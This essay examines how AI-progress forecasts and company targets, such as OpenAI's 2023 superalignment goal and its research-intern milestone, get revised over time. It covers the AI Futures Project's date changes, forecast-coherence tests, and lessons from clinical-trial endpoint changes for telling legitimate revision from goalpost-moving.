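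Someone also has to decide which problems are worth working on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can do this. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write safety research proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5, discuss their disagreements in pairs and score them again. From these scores they built 92 pairs of proposals in which one scored at least two points higher and the researchers were confident in their judgment. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the higher-scoring proposal 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human researchers.

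With only 92 pairs, someone guessing at random would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. It did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, scoring 69 percent, which implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues suspect that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

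A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The criticism is fair, and the benchmark also measures agreement with experts rather than which proposals would have worked. But models seem to have a similar weakness outside safety. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the work of human researchers in four fields, including automated research. The models were better at finding the directions people were working on than at turning them into the concrete approaches people went on to pursue. When expert reviewers rated proposals without knowing which came from AI, the AI proposals trailed the human ones most on expected success.

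Good judgment may matter less when it is easy to make many attempts. Wen and colleagues question whether agents need research taste if a wide enough variety of ideas produces the same results. This seemed to work in their experiment because the agents could submit as many ideas as they liked and get a score for each. It won't work for a question that has no score. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues point out in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026) that many of the tasks people hope AI will do to manage AI risk have answers that can't practically be tested against experience, and depend on the kind of argument used in philosophy. These tasks are closer to Leike's second group, which the Superalignment team existed to automate.

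### Who inherits the 2023 goal

Sutskever and Leike signed the 2023 announcement and left within a year, so it is unclear who, if anyone, should answer for the goal in July 2027.

The goal itself belongs to OpenAI. The company published the announcement under its own name, wrote of "our goal" and committed its own computing power, which it still controlled after two employees left. If a company's goals expired whenever the people who wrote them left, it could escape any long-term target through ordinary staff turnover. New leaders may have good reasons to drop an old goal, but until they say they have dropped it, outsiders can reasonably assume it stands.

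Forecasts are different because they belong to the people who made them. If Leike thought in 2023 that success by 2027 was likely, that remains Leike's forecast after a change of employer. It should also have allowed for the chance that the team would break up, since many ambitious projects end that way. A forecast conditional on keeping the team and getting the computing power would be void now, but the announcement contained no such condition and no probability. OpenAI wrote only that it was optimistic that a focused effort "can solve this problem", and that success wasn't guaranteed.

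The research program moved to Anthropic along with some of the researchers. Leike joined the company in May 2024 and co-authored the April study. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had also worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, co-authored both that study and the August one. The April study is about weak-to-strong generalization, on which the Superalignment team published the first work in December 2023. But Anthropic never promised to align superintelligence by July 2027, so that deadline doesn't apply to it, however much of the original plan it carries out.

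Suppose Anthropic, or someone else, solved the problem by July 2027 anyway. Anyone who had forecast that somebody would solve it by then would be right. OpenAI could take some credit for starting the work, but it would not have met its own goal. People who bet on the outcome have to settle in advance whether the solution must come from OpenAI, as with the Metaculus question on the 2027 deadline.

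Pachocki succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist and is the person closest to having inherited the 2023 goal. In September 2026, ten months before the deadline, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". That standard is lower than the one OpenAI set in 2023, because it concerns the next few generations of models rather than superintelligence. If no lab had met it, OpenAI had not met the 2023 goal by then either. Pachocki didn't say whether OpenAI still intends to meet that goal.

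## Restated dates

OpenAI changed the subject of its target between 2023 and 2025. More often, forecasters keep the same milestone and give it a new date. A forecaster can honestly say every year that human-level AI is five years away without ever changing their mind, though people who have heard this for years tend to conclude that someone is bluffing.

### Always five years away

Suppose a forecaster thinks that, as long as a milestone hasn't arrived, it has the same chance, h, of arriving in the next year. The chance that five years pass without it is (1 − h)⁵. If the median is five years, the milestone is as likely as not to arrive within that time, so

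(1 − h)⁵ = 0.5, which gives h = 1 − 0.5^(1/5) ≈ 0.13

If a year passes and the milestone isn't reached, the forecaster has learned nothing about the years ahead, so each still has a 13 percent chance and the median is still five years away. Someone who said 2030 in 2025 will then say 2031 in 2026 and 2032 in 2027 without being dishonest.

The forecaster hasn't contradicted themselves, but each year without the milestone is evidence in favor of those who expected a longer wait. At the outset, the forecaster gave a 50 percent chance of going five years without it, a 25 percent chance of ten and about a 6 percent chance of twenty. A rival who put the chance of its arrival at only 2 percent a year gave an 82 percent chance of going ten years without it. If ten years do pass without it, the evidence favors the rival by more than three to one.

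Few people who forecast AI think a milestone that hasn't yet arrived has the same chance of arriving each year, because they expect progress to build up. For example, someone might be sure that a milestone will arrive within ten years and consider every moment in that period equally likely, which puts their median five years away. If the milestone doesn't arrive in the first year, nine years remain and the median is four and a half years away, so the median date is only six months later than before.

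A forecast date can also slip by more than the time that has passed, even without outside news, if the forecaster was unsure how hard the problem is. Suppose they think the chance of reaching the milestone each year is equally likely to be 30 percent (the problem is easy) or 5 percent (it is hard). Their median is about four and a half years away. A year without the milestone is more likely if the problem is hard, so after one passes, they think the problem is more likely to be hard. Their median is now almost five and a half years away, which is nearly two years later than the original date.

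When a forecast date slips by two years in a single year, the passage of time doesn't fully explain the change. The forecaster may have taken the lack of progress as a sign that the problem is hard, heard some other bad news, or started forecasting a harder milestone under the same name. Readers can't tell which from the dates alone. A date that moves closer always needs an explanation, because a year in which the milestone isn't reached rules out only the earliest dates, and that can't make the median earlier.

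### A test for revised probabilities

The probability of one fixed event, such as a particular milestone arriving by the end of 2028, is much easier to audit than a median date. If the forecaster is coherent, meaning that they update their probabilities correctly as evidence comes in, the expected next change in that probability is always zero. They may well expect to change their mind, but if they expected the probability to rise on average, they should raise it now.

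Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this into a test of how much a forecaster moves. They measured movement by squaring each change in probability and adding up the squares. They measured uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50 percent and zero at 0 or 100 percent. If a forecast goes from p to p′, a little algebra gives

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

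The left side is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. The right side averages zero because a coherent forecaster's p′ equals p on average. The expected movement over any period therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so people who keep changing their minds should, on average, be getting closer to an answer.

Suppose a forecaster goes from 50 percent to 70, then 40, then 60, and then the event happens. The squared changes are 0.04, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.16, which add up to 0.33. Uncertainty fell from 0.25 to zero, so the forecaster moved about a third more than expected. That is fine, because the sum of squared changes and the drop in uncertainty need to match only on average.

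The total movement of a coherent forecast can differ widely from its expected value, as the constant-chance forecaster shows. Asked whether the milestone will arrive within five years, they start at 50 percent and, if it doesn't arrive, fall to 43, 34, 24, 13 and finally zero. Their total movement is only 0.05, a fifth of the expected 0.25. If the milestone arrives in the fifth year instead, the total is 0.79. Both paths come from the same coherent forecast, and the average total over all possible paths, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 0.25.

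Augenblick and Rabin prove that a single path can never show that someone moved too little, and it can show that they moved too much only in extreme cases. For a question that starts at 50 percent, they prove that a coherent forecaster has less than a 5 percent chance of moving more than about 2.07 in total, and their calculations suggest that the true cutoff is near 1.31. Reaching even 1.31 would take at least five full swings between 30 and 70 percent.

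The test is more useful when it combines many questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events and found that the forecasts moved 20 percent more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved too much on one event tended to do the same on others. Nobody has published enough regular probabilities about automated AI research for a comparable check.

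The test also doesn't work on a list of expected dates. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so a change of 0.4 is always large, but whether a change of four years is large depends on how wide a range of dates the forecaster considers possible. Augenblick and Rabin show that for any series of expected values, however erratic, some coherent forecaster would very probably produce it. A series of medians published without the spread around them has the same problem.

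The test also fails if someone redefines the event midway. Suppose a forecaster gives a strict reading of "research intern" a 5 percent chance and a lenient one 90 percent, and switches from the strict reading to the lenient one without saying so. The apparent movement is 0.72, about 15 times the total a coherent forecaster expects on a question that starts at 5 percent, even though they haven't changed their mind. Redefinition can also hide a real change. If someone's confidence in the strict reading falls from 70 to 40 percent and they switch to an easier reading that they consider 70 percent likely, their forecast will appear unchanged.

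### The AI 2027 authors' revisions

The AI Futures Project has published one of the fullest records of changing forecasts about automated AI research. The table gives the median estimates of two of its forecasters, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In the table, "AGI" means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An "Automated Coder" is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

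| Forecast made | AGI, Kokotajlo | AGI, Lifland | Automated Coder, Kokotajlo | Automated Coder, Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 | — | — |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | — | — |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | — | — |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | — | — | November 2027 | January 2030 |

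The entries up to January 2026 come mainly from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which treats a year given without a month as the middle of that year. On that basis, Kokotajlo's AGI date moved about three and a half years later during 2025, and Lifland's moved about as far in the nine months after April. Both shifts are much longer than the periods in which they happened, so the passing of time can't explain them.

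Kokotajlo and Lifland both gave reasons for their new dates. In February 2025 Kokotajlo said that he was convinced by an argument about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work, and that a slowdown in pretraining, the first stage of training a model, had probably shaped his intuitions. By November he thought progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland's July revision followed evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down, and corrections to the group's forecasting model. Those corrections meant that the earlier date was partly a mistake, as the group acknowledged, and were not new evidence about AI.

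AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed direction, moving both forecasters' Automated Coder medians about a year and a half earlier over three months. They changed their forecasts mainly because the length of coding tasks AI could complete, as measured by METR, was growing faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the task length an Automated Coder would need to handle with an 80% success rate, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. The milestone was still that a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI, but he had changed his guess about which test result would correspond to it. The predicted date is very sensitive to such guesses. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines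 model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing one parameter of the AI Futures Project's model, which governs whether task lengths grow faster than exponentially, could move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049.

The August forecasts are a little harder to compare with the earlier ones because AI Futures Project announced that it would from then on assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. It had been unclear whether the earlier forecasts allowed for governments slowing development, though some authors had explicitly assumed that they didn't. The difference could be large. Someone who gives a milestone a 50 percent chance by 2029, including a 20 percent chance that a deliberate slowdown prevents it, should give it 62.5 percent if there is no slowdown (0.5 divided by 0.8). A reader could easily mistake the extra 12.5 points for new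 optimism.

The name of the coding milestone had changed as well. In April 2025 the authors were forecasting a "superhuman coder", which Lifland has since described as "similar but somewhat stronger" than the Automated Coder. Lifland's median was 2030 for the superhuman coder in April 2025 and January 2030 for the Automated Coder in August 2026. Because the Automated Coder is the easier milestone, an August 2026 forecast for the superhuman coder would presumably have been later.

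*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* made the forecasts easier to check by giving a range as well as a median. It put Kokotajlo's chance of an Automated Coder at 10 percent by January 2027, 50 percent by November 2027 and 90 percent by April 2030. Lifland's 90 percent date was October 2070. A reader can turn such ranges into a series of probabilities for one fixed date. Kokotajlo's probability for mid-2028 was below 50 percent in January, 50 percent in April and above 50 percent in August, though the clarified condition makes the last increase less certain.

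The largest jump came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such a system a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

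Their biggest reason was METR's report on the pace of progress at Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI's own contribution had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's model, a speedup of that size by November had less than a 4 percent chance. A coherent forecaster should make a large revision at once when something that unlikely happens, so the jump doesn't show incoherence, but it does count against the August model.

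Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that people should have made many of these updates months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already publishing about their internal pace. If he is right, the August forecasters gave too little weight to evidence they already had, and someone watching them could have predicted which way their forecasts would move. Mowshowitz puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

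A long run of revisions in one direction can be a sign of the same fault. Lifland's median date for AGI moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that nearly every group of forecasters had underestimated AI progress over 18 months, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Forecasters whose dates always move the same way should keep adjusting them until the next revision could be earlier or later.

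But a run of revisions in the same direction doesn't prove bias. The constant-chance forecaster's probability falls every quiet year, and the rare large jump makes up for the small declines. Forecasters also react to the same models and reports, so twenty people who moved the same way in one year aren't twenty separate pieces of evidence. Lifland's next revisions, to 2033 and then 2035, went the other way.

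The AI Futures Project seems to understand the principle. When a reader asked whether another year of data should reduce its uncertainty about the Automated Coder, the project replied that it should in expectation, "or else we're messing something up". The project added that uncertainty could still rise if timelines lengthened, because the possible dates would span more years.

### Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind

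Three days after the November update, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also announced revised dates. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that earlier in the year he would probably have said superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to match the best experts in every field by 2030, plausibly as early as 2027.

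Patel's main reason for the revision was how quickly AI had improved at mathematics, from failing at high school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Patel expects persistent search through well-defined problems, which current AI does very well, to be worth even more in AI research. This is because AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method improves their models, while mathematicians want to understand why something is true. The argument will have failed if agents keep solving hard mathematics problems but their experiments stop producing better models.

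Patel's revision could be anything from one year to many, because "at least the better part of a decade" might mean 2031 or 2035, and "by 2030" has no probability attached. The old forecast is also a recollection. There is some independent record of it, since Patel had spent a year and a half arguing that models' poor ability to learn limits their usefulness, as *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) points out. Patel still holds that view and still rejects the idea that current systems could do all white-collar work. The revision is about how soon AI research will produce better systems.

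Later in November Patel hosted a debate that produced more usable numbers. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo gave more than a 50 percent chance, and the researcher Ege Erdil about 20 percent, to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any human expert. Each should expect their own number to stay the same on average and the other's to move toward it, so how the two forecasts have changed by 2028 will already give some evidence about who was closer.

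### Revisions that reporters invented

Some well-known revisions were not as reported. In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 that January. But his median was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out and December 2030 in January 2026, so the article reported a delay of about two and a half years as one of seven. By the time it appeared, Kokotajlo had been moving his dates earlier since April.

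Similar errors had appeared in the Guardian, the Independent and other newspapers that January. According to the AI Futures Project, reporters had compared its old modal year, the most likely one, with new results that weren't modes. Some had also mistaken the forecast on its website for Kokotajlo's, when it used Lifland's estimates.

The mode and the median of a forecast can be years apart. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later decades. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50 percent. A newspaper that prints the mode one year and the median the next will report a two-year delay even though the forecast hasn't changed.

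In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a dated note to *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. They share the blame for any confusion, since they put 2027 in the title and admit that they didn't give their old medians much prominence.

OpenAI's targets are just as easy to garble because there are two of them. A reporter who confuses the intern's date with the researcher's might print "September 2028". Anyone who compared the article with the October 2025 livestream would find a six-month delay that OpenAI never announced. A scorer can avoid this error by comparing each new date with the claimant's own earlier words and checking that both refer to the same milestone and the same kind of number.

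### A date that hasn't moved

OpenAI's date for the automated AI researcher has stayed at March 2028 since October 2025. The date was about 29 months away when OpenAI announced it and about 15 months away by December 2026. A constant-chance forecaster would have moved it more than a year later in that time. OpenAI may have kept the date because progress has gone about as expected, and it can point to the intern as evidence. But OpenAI also called the date a goal, and a company can keep a goal long after its staff's confidence in reaching it has changed.

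The milestone, a system that delivers larger research projects under human supervision, is also loose enough that OpenAI could change its opinion without changing the date. If OpenAI became less confident about a system that runs whole projects by itself, it could keep March 2028 and settle for one that needs more supervision. If it became more confident, it could expect more of the system by the same date. Outsiders would see no revision in either case. AI 2027 mostly does the opposite, defining the event fairly precisely and letting the date move. This makes its forecasters look less steady than OpenAI but tells readers much more about what they believe.

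The two sets of dates also can't be compared directly. The Superhuman AI Researcher that Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027 has to be worth more to a company than the best human team without AI, while a system could meet OpenAI's description and still depend on human colleagues. OpenAI could therefore meet its March 2028 date even if the forecast by Lifland and colleagues turns out to be years too early. To show whether its expectations have changed, OpenAI would have to keep one definition of the automated AI researcher and publish its probability for March 2028 every few months.

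## Telling goalpost-moving from legitimate revision

People who change a target nearly always have a reason. It may be a good one, or they may have gone looking for it after seeing that they were about to miss. When OpenAI announced its intern, Gear Live pointed out in its headline that the company had "Graded Its Own Work". Grading your own work gives you an opportunity to cheat, but not everyone who has the opportunity takes it. To show that someone moved the goalposts, a critic has to establish five things:

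1. There was a criterion.
2. The claimant had missed it or was likely to.
3. The claimant replaced it with an easier one.
4. The risk of failure explains the change.
5. The claimant presents success on the new criterion as success on the old one.

A charge of goalpost-moving is hard to prove because all five conditions have to be true. A critic who is 80 percent sure of each one, given the ones before it, should be only 33 percent sure of the whole charge.

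### Objections to the charge

OpenAI's best defense against the charge of moving the goalposts on the intern is that nobody had said in October 2025 exactly what an intern must be able to do, so the September definition filled a gap instead of changing an existing criterion. But even vague terms rule some things out. An autocomplete tool would not have been a research intern, even without a written test.

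Vagueness also lets people cheat without changing a word, by choosing what a term means after seeing the results. Evans (2007), in *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed*, gives the example of a 24-week drug trial whose outcome is "CD4 count", a measure of immune cells. This could mean the count at week 24, the change since the start, whether the count doubled, or whether it rose by at least 50 cells. Suppose the drug does nothing, and each reading has a 5 percent chance of showing a benefit by luck. If the four were independent, the chance that at least one showed a benefit would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. They overlap, so the real figure is between 5 and 19 percent. The three readings of "research intern" are nested, so a company that chooses among them afterward is as likely to succeed as if it had chosen the easiest one in advance.

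Outsiders also rarely know whether a company expected to miss. When OpenAI announced its targets for automated research in October 2025, its deadline for solving superintelligence alignment was still 21 months away. It had dissolved the team responsible, but it had not published its odds of meeting the deadline. We know more about the intern target, because OpenAI almost certainly missed it on the strict reading and so had something to gain from a lenient definition.

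A new target can be easier in one way and harder in another. An automated AI researcher has a broader subject than the 2023 goal, but building one is easier than also using it to solve alignment. It is also unclear whether OpenAI replaced the 2023 goal, since it never withdrew it and a company can have two goals. The case for replacement is even weaker for the intern, because the September definition only made the existing target more precise.

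Motive is the hardest part to establish, because a company that has learned something may publish the same definition as one that is afraid of failing. Suppose 60 percent of companies with a failure to hide would define a vague target leniently at the last minute, and so would 40 percent of companies with nothing to hide, because few people choose a harder test. A critic who initially saw a 30 percent chance that OpenAI was hiding a failure should raise it only to 39 percent after seeing the lenient definition. Internal messages about the risk of missing the goal would be much better evidence, but none are public.

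OpenAI did present the intern as a success on the old goal, writing that it had reached "the goal, announced last fall". But it linked to the earlier announcement and gave its definition in the next sentence, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide a change. OpenAI has never said that building an AI researcher would fulfill the 2023 alignment goal, so this part of the charge fails for now.

### Why targets should sometimes change

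Research can show that a target was a poor one. *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint* covers clinical trials in which researchers change the main outcome partway through because scientists have come to prefer a different measure of whether a treatment works. Covid-19 trials prompted the work, and researchers running a trial on bubonic plague also changed their main outcome midway. The paper's statistical method controls the risk of a false positive, provided the trial's own data did not influence the decision to change the outcome.

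Evans goes further, arguing that a change may be ethically necessary when the original question has become irrelevant or another trial has already answered it. Otherwise patients would be taking risks for a useless answer. An AI company could face a milder version of this problem if it aimed for agents that can do three-day tasks, then found that they succeed mostly on tasks nobody needed done. It would be foolish to keep optimizing for task length. OpenAI could similarly argue that superintelligence alignment turned out to be a continuing process rather than a problem with a one-time solution. That would be a serious reason to revise the 2023 goal, but OpenAI did not give it in its September 2026 announcement.

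A critic can accept all this and still insist on scoring the original forecast, because a later decision to change plans doesn't affect how good that forecast was. A company that drops a target because it was badly chosen can still report that it missed the target.

Separating goalpost-moving from legitimate revision can have drawbacks. The Physicians' Health Study tested aspirin, with death from any cause as its main outcome. The monitoring committee recommended stopping the trial because aspirin seemed unlikely to show a benefit on that outcome. By then there was evidence that aspirin helped prevent heart attacks, but the US Food and Drug Administration did not approve it for that purpose because the researchers hadn't chosen heart attacks as the main outcome in advance. The researchers could still publish what they had found about heart attacks, but not as a success on the question they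 had set out to answer.

Some original claims can't sensibly be scored. A truly ill-posed target was neither met nor missed, and a conditional forecast is void if its condition never came true. An abandoned goal is not necessarily a false prediction either. If journalists treat every abandoned goal as a broken promise, companies will stop announcing dates, and outsiders will know less.

The critic's rule should still give the original milestone its own verdict, but also allow that verdict to be "void" or "abandoned", as well as "met" or "missed". The claimant's success at something else should never count as meeting the original milestone.

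### Declared and undeclared changes in clinical trials

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. If they measure twenty things and report only the three that improved, a useless drug can look effective. They therefore specify their outcomes in a protocol or public registry before a trial begins, but many still change them. Evans cites a comparison of 102 Danish trials with their protocols, which found that 62 percent had changed, added or omitted at least one primary outcome. In a similar study of 48 Canadian trials, the figure was 40 percent.

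The CONSORT guidelines, which hundreds of journals endorse, require authors to report any changes made after the trial began and give the reasons, but don't forbid them. The 2025 edition, described in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, keeps this rule.

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) tested whether journals enforce the rule by checking all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each trial, the team listed the outcomes that the researchers had specified before it began, then looked for them in the published paper. If the paper disclosed that an outcome had changed, the team counted it as correctly reported, since there are often valid reasons for a change.

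Even by this generous standard, 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies. The papers correctly reported 76 percent of the primary outcomes and 55 percent of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them, more than five per trial. Authors declared only about 14 percent of the outcomes they added.

The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days.

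COMPare objected only to undeclared changes in trial outcomes, but the editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* complained that it treated any later change as bad science. They wrote that specifying outcomes in advance "is not an altar at which to worship". The *New England Journal* said that interested readers could compare the documents for themselves, but this took the COMPare team between one and seven hours per trial. Goldacre and colleagues also declared their own changes, stating in the paper that they had added two measures at the end of their study.

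An undeclared change doesn't prove a bad motive, and COMPare did not try to judge why researchers had switched outcomes. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review that included eight studies of whether switching helped researchers report statistically significant results. Switching helped in half of the trials. That is probably an underestimate, because reviewers often couldn't see all the outcomes the researchers had measured, but some of the remaining changes may have been innocent.

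To decide whether a change is credible, Evans suggests asking where the new information came from, whether anyone had looked at the trial's results, and who made the decision. In a trial of the diabetes drug pioglitazone, critics suspected the researchers of inventing a favorable outcome after the fact, because an earlier paper had not listed it. The researchers replied that they had added it after the trial began but before they could see which patients had received the drug, and had documented it in a revised analysis plan. If so, they couldn't have chosen it to fit the results.

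### Changes that predict something new

Scientists also adjust theories that have run into trouble, and philosophers have long argued about when this is legitimate. Karl Popper thought that honest thinkers specify in advance what would make them give up their position. Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, was more forgiving and judged a series of theories rather than a single one. He called a change progressive if the new version predicts surprising facts that the old one did not, and if some of those predictions come true. A change is degenerating if it only explains away the failure, for instance through a "content-decreasing (linguistic) reinterpretation", which saves a theory by changing what its words mean.

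The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* retells one of his examples from geometry. For a cube, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Mathematicians conjectured that the answer is 2 for every polyhedron, a solid with flat faces. But a picture frame with diagonal joints has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. A defender could reply that solids with holes aren't "normal" polyhedra. Taken far enough, this reply turns the conjecture into the claim that the answer is 2 for every polyhedron for which the answer is 2, which is true but worthless. A better response would be to look for a rule that also covers solids with holes.

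OpenAI published its definition of "research intern" together with the result, so the definition predicted nothing new. It still has some content, since plenty of systems would fail it, whereas the milestone would be worthless if "research intern" meant whatever the company had built by September 2026.

The AI Futures Project's April 2026 revision made a new prediction. Kokotajlo shortened his estimated doubling time for the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, which raised the expected growth over a year from about 4.5-fold to eightfold. Anyone can compare both figures with METR's later measurements.

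Lakatos's test is less useful for deciding who was right about a particular date. Logic is enough to determine whether a new version predicts more, but finding out whether the predictions are true can take indefinitely long, and a degenerating line of research sometimes recovers. The idea that AI will one day automate alignment research could therefore still be worth pursuing after several missed deadlines, even though every forecast that gave one of those deadlines was wrong.

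### "Right but early"

Experts whose forecasts fail tend to find reasons why they weren't really wrong. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on political and economic trends, and catalogued their explanations for failed forecasts in the 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Some said the conditions for their forecast had never been met, or that an outside shock had changed the outcome. Others said they had almost been right, or were right but early. Still others said politics is too unpredictable to judge anyone by, that they had at least erred on the safer side, or that something unlikely had simply happened.

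Any of these can be true, so Tetlock needed a way to tell whether people were using them as excuses. Before the outcome, he asked experts how likely an event was if their own view of the situation was correct, and how likely it was if a rival view was correct. Their answers imply how much they should change their minds afterward. Suppose an expert is 75 percent sure of their own view, and the event is 80 percent likely if that view is correct but 40 percent likely if the rival view is. If the event doesn't happen, the expert's confidence should fall to 50 percent, because that outcome was three times as likely under the rival view (60 percent against 20).

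Tetlock found that experts whose forecasts had failed changed their minds much less than their own earlier answers implied they should. They were also more inclined to accept excuses such as "the world is unpredictable" than experts whose forecasts had come true. If that were an impartial judgment, the successful experts should have accepted it about as often and put some of their success down to luck.

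The excuse "right but early" is convincing only if the forecaster allowed for a delay in advance. It is tempting for AI forecasters because most milestones will probably arrive eventually. In August 2026, Kokotajlo allowed for a delay by publishing a range as well as a median for the Automated Coder. If it arrives in 2029, it will be later than the median but well within the range. Someone who had said only "by 2027" would be wrong in that case.

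### Five tests for a changed target

These fields suggest five tests for a changed target. The first three come mainly from clinical trials. The direction of the change is included because Tetlock's experts leaned toward explanations that favored them.

- Timing: the claimant made the change before seeing the results that it would affect.
- Disclosure: the claimant announced the change, dated it, and gave the old wording along with the new.
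- Direction: the change did not make the claimant's own position easier to defend.
- Independent reason: the reason would have justified the change even if the results had looked good. It is stronger if, as Lakatos wanted, it also leads to new predictions.
- Preservation of the original: the old claim stays on record and gets its own verdict.

An honest change can fail some of these tests. People often learn that a target was unrealistic by failing to reach it, so an honest revision may come late and make the target easier. But a claimant can always meet the disclosure and preservation tests, even if doing so takes an extra paragraph and is somewhat embarrassing. Preservation alone almost settles whether a revision is legitimate, because someone who says "we missed the old target, and here is a new one" can't be presenting success on the new target as success on the old one, whatever their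 motive for changing it.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a company secretly raises the bar for its AI intern to handling week-long tasks, and then announces that it has missed its goal. The company has misled its audience, who will think that AI fell short of the target they had heard about, even though it hasn't moved the goalposts in the usual sense of protecting itself.

A change that makes a target harder in one respect can hide another that makes it easier. If a company raises the task length from three days to five but quietly allows twice as much human help, it can claim to have exceeded its goal. Undeclared changes are therefore a problem whether they make the target harder or easier. OpenAI's move from AGI to superintelligence in 2023 passes the disclosure test, since the company announced and explained it.

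A change based on private information is harder to judge. CAPRICORN was a trial of the drug carvedilol in patients whose hearts had weakened after a heart attack, and its primary outcome was death from any cause. *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations* recounts that a monitoring committee, which saw the results as they came in, noted that fewer patients were dying than expected and that the trial would therefore be too small to give a clear answer. The steering committee then added a broader primary outcome, death or a hospital stay for heart problems. To keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5 percent, it allotted 4.5 percentage points to the new outcome and 0.5 to deaths alone.

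The committee meant the change to make success more likely, but it had the opposite effect. In the final results, 12 percent of patients on carvedilol had died, compared with 15 percent of those on a placebo. A difference that large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time, so it would have passed the original threshold of 5 percent, but it failed the new one of 0.5 percent. The broader outcome showed no significant benefit. The direction of a change should therefore be judged by what people could expect when they made it, not by how it turned out.

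AI companies nearly always have private information of this kind. OpenAI's staff see their agents' results every day, so they can't redefine "intern" without some idea of whether the agents will meet the new definition. Evans points out that even an investigator's informal impressions can influence such a decision, and recommends leaving it to people who haven't seen the data. A company that won't do this can at least publish what it knew when it made the change.

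Announcing in advance when a target may change didn't prevent a dispute over ISCHEMIA, a heart trial with 5,179 patients. The trial compared routine invasive treatment, such as stents or bypass surgery, with trying medication first. When it began in 2012, the primary outcome was a heart attack or death from cardiovascular causes. In January 2018 the investigators added resuscitated cardiac arrest and hospital stays for unstable angina or heart failure.

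The investigators had planned for this. David Maron, who helped lead the trial, explains in *A conversation with Dr. David J. Maron* that the grant application included all five events. The team narrowed the list to two before launch, but wrote into the protocol that it could, after review by an independent body, return to the original five if too few events occurred. *Unstable Angina as a Component of Primary Composite Endpoints* adds that the additional events were relevant to patients' quality of life and the cost of their care.

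Correia and Rassi (2018), in *Downstream Change of the Primary Endpoint in the ISCHEMIA Trial*, objected to the change. They argued that the low number of deaths and heart attacks was itself an important finding, because it meant that invasive treatment had less to prevent. Doctors in the trial also knew who had received the invasive treatment, which might have affected their decisions about whom to admit to hospital. ClinicalTrials.gov, the public registry, didn't carry the full 2012 protocol until February 2018, a month after the change, so an outsider relying on it would have learned about the plan only after the investigators had used it.

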